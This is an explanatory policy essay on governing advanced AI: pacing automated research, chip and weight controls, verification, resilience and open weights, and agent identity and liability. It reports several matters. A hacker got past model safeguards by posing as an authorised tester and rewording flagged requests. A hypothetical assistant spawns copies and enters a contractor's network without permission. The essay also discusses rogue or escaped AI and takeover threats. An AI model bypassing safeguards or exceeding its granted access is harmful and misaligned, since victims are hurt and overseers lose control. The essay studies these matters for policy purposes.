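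Suppose a developer uses 40% of its compute to serve customers, 30% for risky research and 30% for other research. Under a plan to limit risky research, it might cut that share to 10%, then give 10 of the freed percentage points to safety research and 10 to serving more customers. The chips would stay in use, and the company would still earn revenue from them.

The institute doesn't think the evidence justifies imposing limits now, and it leaves open which activities should count and how forcefully the government should act. It wants the guidelines ready in advance, partly because it expects a frightened public to demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. It says that even paced research could progress much faster than research does today. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, also values the plan for the options it creates, and argues that having fewer options will lead to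 worse outcomes.

The plan has a weakness if many people can build AI. Some business customers may use the extra compute to improve their own models. Moving compute from research to customers could therefore slow the frontier while increasing the number of AI builders. To prevent this, the provider would have to monitor its customers for AI research, and the government would have to decide how much of it to allow.

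Under Amodei's newer proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Safety work would be exempt. Even if training took no time, a company could complete only about six of these cycles a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The company could keep using its older models in the meantime, so the rule would slow recursive self-improvement much more than ordinary research.

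Enforcing the wait would be harder if developers stopped releasing distinct models. A company that improves a system a little every day could say it never has a new model. The law would need to define how much improvement triggers a new wait, and someone would have to measure it. Chan and colleagues suggest a related rule that limits how much capabilities can increase within a set period, which avoids having to define a new model.

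They also suggest allowing development to continue only if monitoring is adequate, testing automated research systems on networks cut off from the internet, and preparing ways to pause particular computing jobs in data centres. Governments could use tax incentives, prizes and promises to buy the results to steer companies towards safety research and neglected diseases. Governments could also help society adapt by writing emergency plans, funding medical countermeasures, and giving citizens and civil society AI tools to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. The Institute for Progress notes that better defences would also raise the level of risk at which pacing becomes necessary.

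### Keeping weights and chips out of other hands

Slowing the leaders achieves little if someone can steal their models. The Institute for Progress believes that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights from AI companies. It wants the government to agree on security guidelines and build a trial facility that meets one of the top two levels of RAND's security scale. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger version $277 million to $345 million. These sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but Clymer and colleagues expect that protecting an entire company from the most capable attackers would take years.

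A company must also guard against the AI agents that do its research. Sarma and colleagues observe that these agents have an insider's access to the company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build, without stealing anything.

Chips are easier to control than model weights because nobody can copy them over the internet. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies make using equipment from a few suppliers. A government can require licences to sell the equipment, export the chips, or rent them out through cloud services. It can refuse a licence when it distrusts the buyer, and keep a register of where the chips go.

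China has obtained foreign AI computing power despite these controls. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about ten times as much to use. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by buying chips that the US has approved for sale, smuggling others, ordering from foreign factories through front companies, and renting chips in other countries. The White House claims that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on chips rented in Thailand.

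The institute supports three bills to close these gaps. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would write export limits on advanced chips into law, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where chips are. The institute also wants American companies to share information about Chinese rivals that distil their models.

The paper estimates that the US leads China by about eight months, and that stopping distillation and improving chip controls could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. Stopping distillation would add about seven months, according to an industry estimate, and better chip controls would add "several" more. The total reaches two years only if "several" means at least nine, so the figure is very optimistic.

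Chip controls also weaken with time. The institute says that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 next year. A government would have to lower its licensing threshold just as quickly and regulate many more buyers each time. These controls can create an adaptation buffer, meaning time to prepare defences before a frontier capability becomes widely available, but they are unlikely to keep a capability scarce permanently.

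Licensing also gives the government broad discretion. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to halt two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the workaround was simply to ask the model to fix some code, and older models could find the same weaknesses. The episode shows that a government can act within hours, but might do so on weak evidence.

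### Verification between states

If the United States and China agreed to limit automated research, each would need to know that the other was complying. The Institute for Progress argues that without better technology, the two countries would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down whole data centres, so pacing would amount to a pause.

Researchers are working on more selective methods. Meters in a data centre could record power use and other signals that help show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Secure hardware in the chips could confirm certain facts about a computing job without revealing the data. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether there was a breach of the rules, and then have its memory of them erased.

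In a spot check, an inspector's system re-runs a small sample of the other side's computing jobs and compares the results with what that side declared. If 1% of the jobs break the agreement, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The sample has to be random, and spot checks don't work for data centres that a state has kept secret. Intelligence agencies would have to look for those using satellites, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

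None of these methods is ready. The institute optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. It proposes a consortium of government and industry, test hardware, a model data centre, and a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. This work seems worth funding regardless of one's view on pacing, because governments need to know what they can verify before they can tell which agreements are possible.

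### Closed gates and nonproliferation

Some proposals would restrict AI much more than these do. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that humanity should not develop artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. He would allow powerful AI tools but not systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He proposes hard caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one, which governments would enforce by tracking chips.

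The Institute for Progress would let a company resume risky research once it had made that research safe enough. Aguirre would keep his gates closed until people had shown they could control the systems beyond them, and he doubts they can do so soon. His training cap is ten times Illinois's threshold for a frontier model, so most businesses would never approach it. But as training becomes more efficient, the systems he wants to prevent may fit under the cap, and governments would then have to lower it.

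Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams quotes Casar's call to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". A permanent ban is appealing because no one has to judge how fast development should go. But its supporters still have to define the systems they want to ban and detect attempts to build one before they succeed.

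*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, includes a nonproliferation plan to keep catastrophic AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. States would treat advanced chips somewhat as they treat nuclear material, with licences, records of where each chip is, and hardware features that could disable smuggled ones. They would guard model weights like weapons secrets, and developers would add safeguards so that the public could use a model without getting help to build weapons.

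The chip controls would not by themselves slow the leading developers. In a separate discussion of deterrence, the paper expects rival states to restrain one another through the threat of sabotage. Someone could therefore support the chip controls but oppose Amodei's waiting period, or support the waiting period but oppose a monopoly for the companies and states already ahead.

### What companies and governments have done

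In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress report that the signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down, but the letter didn't specify when anyone should use it. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support.

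Amodei's September essay was more specific, proposing three steps. First, every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep chip controls on China and strengthen protection against theft and distillation. Elon Musk endorsed the call for pacing. Outlook India reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back what they developed.

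The industry's later White House accord recommended measures similar to embedding evaluators. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Earlier in the year, he had asked for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw unacceptably risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The new principles extend oversight to training and internal use.

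Anthropic has begun a weaker version of the waiting period on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities to safety, alignment and oversight, and that the company plans to move more than 100 others.

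These drawbacks are real, but the slowdown has been modest. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), notes that OpenAI and Anthropic took measures to slow development after September but continued to release frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it announced the delay. It has since put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

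Progress between governments has been slower still. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI risks in September, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. The Institute for Progress wants the two countries to use the dialogue to write common guidelines for automated research and choose verification methods. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but neither limits what anyone may build. A hotline could still help if an escaped agent attacked computers in both countries and each government suspected the other.

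### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that regulating companies with many lawyers lets them write the rules and shut everyone else out. Freedom Bunker also quotes his complaint that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI without mentioning how to align the officials who would control it. Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome, since Anthropic went public in November.

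The objection is much stronger against some of these measures than others. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier falls mainly on the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. Embedded evaluators need not burden small firms if the law requires them only at frontier developers. The Institute for Progress also sets a condition that new rules should not concentrate power in a few companies, and its plan would give start-ups more access to existing models.

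Chip licences, weight security and action against distillation are meant to keep others from catching up. They protect incumbents even if nobody intends that, so supporters of nonproliferation have to argue that the safety is worth the loss of competition. Agreements between companies to slow down also risk reducing competition, because companies that may lawfully agree on the pace of research might also agree on prices or customers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

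Dropping all the rules would be a mistake, since a company that reached full automation first could itself shut out competitors. It would be better to publish the thresholds, apply them equally, let companies appeal, and make the restrictions expire unless legislators renew them. Small builders would then at least know what they were allowed to do and for how long.

### Does restraint help rivals?

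The other common objection is that a careful developer or country that slows down lets a less careful one take the lead. For a single company, this is a serious problem. Amodei says that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so he considers even a six-week delay substantial. Anthropic can't take many such delays without falling behind if Google and OpenAI continue at full speed. This is a good argument for a law that binds all of them, rather than for relying on voluntary pauses.

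The gap between countries leaves more room for delay. Six weeks is about a sixth of the eight-month American lead over China that the Institute for Progress estimates, and Amodei estimates a lead of 6 to 12 months. But the extra "year or two" that he wants could use up the whole lead. If American companies worked at half speed for two years while Chinese companies worked at full speed, the Americans would lose a year's progress relative to the Chinese.

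That calculation assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on copying American models. If distillation accounts for about seven months of the gap, a slower American frontier would slow them too. Mowshowitz also thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. A government that relied on these arguments and turned out to be wrong would struggle to regain the lead, so it should pace development in short steps and check what its rivals do at each one.

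The harder problem is that Amodei and the Institute for Progress want the United States to cooperate with China while restricting its access to chips. They believe the controls give the United States time and bargaining power. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China has little reason to accept limits that would keep it permanently behind. To win its agreement, the United States might have to offer some access to chips in return for verified compliance, but neither the chip bills nor Amodei's three steps include such an exchange.

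## The case for letting the capability spread and strengthening defences

Critics of these restrictions would put most of the effort into defences instead. They think that nobody can keep an AI capability scarce for long, that trying to gives a few companies and officials too much power, and that safety measures work best where the harm would occur. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder version of this view. It presents defences as a complement to controls on development, and argues that these controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows and that they block good uses along with bad ones.

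Most of these critics take the dangers seriously. Helen Toner, who led the CSET workshop report, agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, and that some people will try. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely stop models with these capabilities from spreading.

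### The adaptation buffer

Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The most advanced models take more and more compute, so a government can track them by watching a few large clusters of chips. But terrorists only need a model that is good enough for their purpose, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls every year after someone first achieves it. According to Toner, it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class cluster to run on a gaming chip in a laptop.

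She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by monitoring enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given level of AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

Toner therefore treats a capability's period of scarcity as an adaptation buffer, which works in four steps:

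1. Tests show that frontier models have a dangerous capability or will soon have it.
2. For a while only a few developers have it, and the cost of reproducing it falls.
3. Defenders use this time to prepare for attackers who will have it too.
4. The capability becomes cheap enough for almost anyone, and the buffer ends.

If attackers have to train their own model, the length of the buffer depends on how far the cost must fall and how quickly it does so:

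buffer in years = log(first cost ÷ cost an attacker can afford) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose a capability first costs $100 million and an attacker can afford $1 million. If the cost falls tenfold each year, defenders have a buffer of two years to prepare. If it falls threefold each year, they have a little over four. But the buffer ends at once if someone publishes or steals the model's weights.

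Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private and delay open releases, and forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This brings her closer to supporters of nonproliferation than her title suggests. She also thinks chip export controls could limit who builds frontier clusters, though they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

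### What a government would do about software flaws

The ability to find software flaws is a good test of the idea because its buffer, the time before the capability spreads, has already begun. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the company expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

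Toner says the work of strengthening defences starts as soon as tests give a clear forecast. A government could then begin teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks to expect and planning how the economy would recover from a major one.

Once a few companies have the capability, they can give defenders early access. According to Just Security, Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with 40 other organisations. Even with so few participants, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through an Anthropic vendor.

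In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that early access achieves little unless the government also decides whom to help first. They would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software that many sectors share. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* adds that Congress should require, or at least strongly encourage, checks across government and civilian networks, and should pay for work by local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects.

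As the cost falls, the government would help turn the models into tools that a hospital or water company can use. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest testing these tools on digital copies of real control systems, so that a mistake doesn't cut off anyone's water. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, and send engineers to install them where an organisation can't afford its own engineers.

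Once the capability is widely available, the government has to assume that attackers have it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes this situation as one where everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. By then the most exposed systems should be ready, and the government would rely on monitoring, quick repairs and recovery plans.

The weak point of this plan is repairing flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and similar models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Engineers have to test each fix, because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy, which held the virus back for two years but ended in a wave of deaths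 because too few elderly people were vaccinated and the vaccines were weaker than Western ones.

They acknowledge that buffers also have drawbacks. Giving only a selected few early access delays the benefits for everyone else and makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model.

### Resilience over nonproliferation

The most detailed argument against restriction is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society prepares in advance, so that a shock is less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe.

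Critics of nonproliferation think it would make society less resilient. If only a few models exist, many products depend on the same one, and attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them. In the 2000s, worms spread this way through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. A country that has relied on keeping models secret also has few other defences if the weights leak.

They also don't expect safeguards inside a model to stop misuse, because the model often lacks the context to detect it. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a user who is selling something from one who is stealing passwords. Email filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

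Uren describes a case that supports this. A hacker with questionable skills used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, while telling the models he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He then reworded his requests and carried on. Developers may be able to build better safeguards, but a real security tester would have made much the same requests.

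Narayanan and Kapoor sort their policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building technical knowledge in government and requiring transparency from developers
- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and encouraging defenders to adopt AI
- promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators

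They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. They admit that the last group could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while preparing to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026 after the Mythos announcement, treats an intervention as more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, if it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Serious nonproliferation would probably do all three. Because open models follow closed ones within months, the government would have to restrict open weights and even paid access, and then do something similar for the next powerful technology.

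Supporters of letting the capability spread cite encryption as a warning against restrictions. The US government once restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released encryption software. Courts and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is limited because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a better precedent, the automated tools that have searched software for flaws for years. These tools were also far better than people at finding flaws and were freely available, and defenders gained the most from them because they had deeper access to their own systems.

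Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little of what they recommend. A president can restrict a company with one order, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at. This is a serious problem for their plan, because if the buffer lasts only months, a government that takes years to pass a budget for hospital security will act too late.

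### Defence without central control

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants developers to speed up technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack, provided those technologies don't give more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

He thinks these two conditions support each other because people can remain free when defence is easy. When attack is easy, frightened people accept a protector, who may then stay in power permanently.

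Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, people carry pocket testers, and anyone can look up how to make the vaccine. About 60% of people choose to wear masks when a tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak. The numbers are plausible. If filtering has cut the spread to two new infections per patient, and 60% of people stop passing the disease on, each patient infects 0.8 others on average, so the outbreak shrinks.

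The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about what happens to people when AI can do their work, turns similar ideas into a programme with the slogan "avert, diffuse, democratize". Averting catastrophes comes first because a disaster would lead governments to centralise control of AI, so the essays argue that people who care most about liberty should be the strongest supporters of defensive technology. They propose government-backed crash programmes, modelled on the US effort to develop Covid vaccines, to fund measures such as screening DNA orders, monitoring wastewater for pathogens, and using AI to rewrite old, insecure software.

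To diffuse AI, developers would build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. Small businesses could adapt cheap models using their own local knowledge. The aim is to keep people economically useful for as long as possible because, according to the essays, states and companies may otherwise lose their incentive to care about them. Democratising means strengthening institutions, with faster courts and legislatures, stricter anti-corruption laws, and AI systems that track what the government does.

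The essays also propose banning AI systems from owning assets, holding shares or sitting on company boards. Agents could still do nearly all the work in a human-AI company, but a person would have to own it. The ban seems a useful safeguard that restricts freedom only slightly, although a company could comply by having a person sign whatever the agents propose.

### How powerful they expect AI to become

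These writers recommend many of the same defences but imagine very different futures.

| Who | Expected power of AI | Restrictions they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not meaningfully more capable than people working with AI | Transparency and reporting rules; brief delays that help defenders |
| Toner | Left open; very fast progress is possible | Delays to open releases; chip controls aimed at the frontier |
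| Buterin | Superintelligence, perhaps in 5 years, perhaps in 50 | Liability; an emergency cut in computing power |
| The Intelligence Curse | Eventually able to do every task a person can | Identity checks for buyers of synthetic DNA; a ban on AI owning assets |

In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". If he is right, ordinary institutions will have time to adapt, and an attacker with AI will face defenders with similar tools and more resources. Tight restrictions would then take away a lot of freedom while adding little safety.

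If AI becomes much more capable than any group of people, defenders will have to trust AI systems whose work they can't check. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become that capable. They predict, for example, that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that evidence has already disproved some of these predictions or soon will. The predictions are only an indirect test of how dangerous AI might become, because AI could be poor at forecasting elections and still be very good at designing pathogens.

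### Open-weight models as a means of defence

Advocates of open-weight models argue that people shouldn't need anyone's permission to defend themselves. A company that rents a closed model can lose access if the price rises, the provider drops it or a government intervenes, as the White House did with Mythos 5 in June. With an open-weight model, the company can search its software for flaws on its own computers and keep the results private. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the current restrictions on access are excessive and probably harm security in the long run.

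Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects self-sovereign agents to appear whatever governments do, including some that people release on purpose. He thinks banning open-weight models would not prevent this, and finds it plausible that people should want more of these models, so that they have the best possible means of self-defence.

Letting the capability spread helps defenders only if a lack of access is holding them back. Large software companies can use a better model immediately, but a small hospital may have nobody to run it. Ee and Kraprayoon's proposals for funding and engineers matter more to that hospital than a free download of the model.

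Attackers must also gain less from the release than defenders do. This is more likely if attackers could soon get a similar model anyway. Uren thinks the hacker who used Claude and GPT could now get the same level of automation from an open model on his own machine, so withholding a slightly better one would not have stopped him for long. The case for release is much weaker if it would give attackers something they could not otherwise get for years.

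Finally, owning the model has to help with defence. It does in cybersecurity, because a company can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own code. But a family can't protect itself from a new virus by running a biology model at home. The case for open weights is therefore good for many coding models but poor for models with specialised skills in designing pathogens. Developers could try to remove such skills before release, but Narayanan and Kapoor list this among the nonproliferation measures that they believe, with limited exceptions, make society less resilient.

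### Harms that allow no second attempt

Societies usually improve their defences after something goes wrong. Factories became safer after fires, and software after worms. Learning from disasters is no help if the first one kills millions of people or puts AI systems permanently beyond human control.

On bioweapons, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker with the right information still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical laboratory skills. Governments can make these steps harder now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and this works whether or not the attacker used AI. It's a good argument for screening, but it becomes less reassuring if AI can coach a novice through the laboratory work.

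The Intelligence Curse relies on several layers of defence, each of which catches some of what the others miss. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. The chance of at least one success is about 1% with ten attempts, but 63% with a thousand. Layers therefore work well against rare attacks, but less so if cheap AI makes attempts common. They also have to be independent, which they won't be if the same model can find a way around each one.

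Loss of control is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero, and expect the defences against misuse to help here too. Buterin similarly says that an AI trying to take over the world would hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and he wants defences against each. Toner says her argument for adaptation covers only misuse by people, because humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself.

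### If automated AI development shortens the buffer

Automated AI development could leave much less time for all of this. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball describes a slow case in which noticeably better models arrive every one or two months, compared with every three or four months when he wrote. In his fast case, superintelligence arrives between a few months and a couple of years after automated research begins in earnest. He thinks something in between is most likely.

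If a tenfold speed-up like the one Chan and colleagues estimate made costs fall ten times as fast, the two-year buffer in the earlier example would shrink to about ten weeks. A hospital might spend that long just approving a new security tool. AI could speed up the writing and testing of fixes, but physical defences such as air filters would still take time to install. The buffer would shrink less if frontier developers kept the more efficient methods to themselves, but that would concentrate power in the way these writers want to avoid.

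Toner concedes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She still thinks making the most of each buffer is a better use of effort than trying to block access.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers already rely heavily on AI, and that its role is more likely to keep growing gradually than to jump suddenly through recursive self-improvement. That was reasonable when they wrote it, but gradual automation can still be fast. By Anthropic's measure, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Ee and Kraprayoon hope that the institutions they propose would help defenders adapt to later jumps in capability, but don't say how these institutions would cope with a much shorter buffer. Uren doesn't address the question.

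The Intelligence Curse accepts in a footnote that the right policy depends on how quickly an AI could improve itself. If a rogue AI could reach overwhelming power almost immediately, the priority would be to minimise the chance that anyone ever creates one. If improvement is slower, a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world where many others also have capable AI. The Intelligence Curse considers slower improvement more likely, so it favours spreading AI widely.

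Buterin's answer is the most concrete, and it involves restriction. He would begin with legal liability for harm, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The same approval would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own military.

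He regards both measures as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. But manufacturers would have to build the switch into their chips before the emergency, so governments that want to rely on defences and keep a pause in reserve would have to agree on this part of the restriction in advance.

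## Regulating human-AI companies through identity, registration and liability

Governments regulate millions of companies that they almost never inspect. This works because a company has a registered name, people who answer for it, and assets that a court can seize if it harms someone. Some lawyers and researchers want to extend this system to human-AI companies. They would regulate the business rather than its models or chips, by establishing who runs the AI agents, who can stop them, and who pays for any damage.

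This approach could handle far more AI builders than inspection can. Liability mostly applies after something goes wrong, so a government doesn't need to spend eleven weeks reviewing every company, and people who harm nobody can build what they like. But it works only if victims can find the company and the company has something to lose.

### Companies with few people and many agents

In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) predicts that human-AI companies will create a "capital-heavy, human-light economy". Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, expects these companies to trade more and more with one another, forming a "machine economy" inside the human one. Some might eventually have no people running them.

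In an Oxford lecture that he published in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) expects that by November 2027 there will be autonomous companies with revenues of tens of millions of dollars, and several human-AI companies with revenues of hundreds of millions to billions. He also expects companies with 10,000 AI workers for every person, but gives no date for them.

That ratio is far from current practice. At OpenAI in August, agents ran for about three workdays for every human workday. Clark says Anthropic feels more like a company of 40,000 people than one of 4,000, but that tenfold difference is an impression, not a measurement. His revenue forecast for human-AI companies will be easier to meet, partly because he doesn't define how much of the work AI must do, so Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, might already count.

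The evidence for fully autonomous companies is much weaker. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer who reported that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A cheap agent costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week if it runs continuously, so a business like this would barely cover its costs. A company with revenue of $10 million a year earns nearly a thousand times as much each week. According to the BBC, Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became a millionaire. But most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually the launch of a joke cryptocurrency.

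Agents do better in benchmark tests, where they can often earn more than they cost. But each test covers one isolated task, while a real business has to find customers, work across several platforms and adjust when prices or rules change.

The law will therefore probably have to deal first with companies in which a few people direct many agents. These are easier to regulate than autonomous companies because there is someone to hold responsible, but the people in charge can't approve every action their agents take.

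### Connecting an agent to a person

When an AI agent's action harms someone, a court has to find out whose agent it was. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how hard this could be. A man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, brings in some small open-source agents and consults AI services run by other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because one of the agents has used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

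The three scholars use the term "thin" identification for connecting every AI action to a responsible human, and compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe how it could work:

- Identity binding verifies who a user is and links that identity to an agent or its actions.
- A certificate makes claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has.
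- An agent ID is a unique identifier that holds this information and can connect sub-agents to the agent that created them.

Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities look up the owner without revealing who it is to other drivers. They suggest that in an agent-run company, at least one human should be able to answer for each agent. If five people run 10,000 agents, each person would answer for 2,000. A court would then have someone to question, even if that person knew very little about what a particular agent did.

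*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing can replace the evidence a victim needs to connect a harmful action to an agent, and the agent to a person or company. Monitoring agents, publishing their reputations and restricting them in advance all help, but none of these gives a victim someone to sue.

The paper describes a national identity system that its authors' organisations, which include Chinese state bodies, planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Users prove their identity once and then link each of their agents to it. Sub-agents can inherit the link. The businesses that deal with an agent never learn who is behind it. The Ministry of Public Security knows each user's identity but not which agents they have, while the State Information Center knows which agents belong to a pseudonym but not whose pseudonym it is. To identify an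 agent's owner, a legal authority must compel both to cooperate. He and colleagues admit that a state able to do this can identify anyone, so users' privacy depends on how well the country's courts protect it.

Other identification schemes are at an earlier stage. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agent identification came up repeatedly at a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The US standards agency NIST is considering digital passports for agents, according to The Business Times' *AI agents, we’re going to need to see some ID*. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, has joined a project to show who is behind an agent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*.

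Some of these schemes help people choose an agent but don't identify anyone they could sue. A protocol for the Ethereum platform, described in Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, has registries for agents' identities, customer feedback and independent checks. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) finds that emerging identity systems can establish that an agent is genuine but don't link its actions to a person who is liable for them.

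Buyers also need to be able to tell agents apart. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should. If buyers can't reliably tell these machines from the others, they multiply until AI produces only more AI and people have nothing left to consume. The model leaves out many defences that real economies have, but it suggests that agents without reliable identities could do damage even if each transaction looked harmless.

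### Registering builders and recording where models come from

A register would list each company that sells models or runs agents, along with a person who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an independent register that ties each agent to an identified legal person and that anyone can check at machine speed. An agent could then look up another before signing a contract with it.

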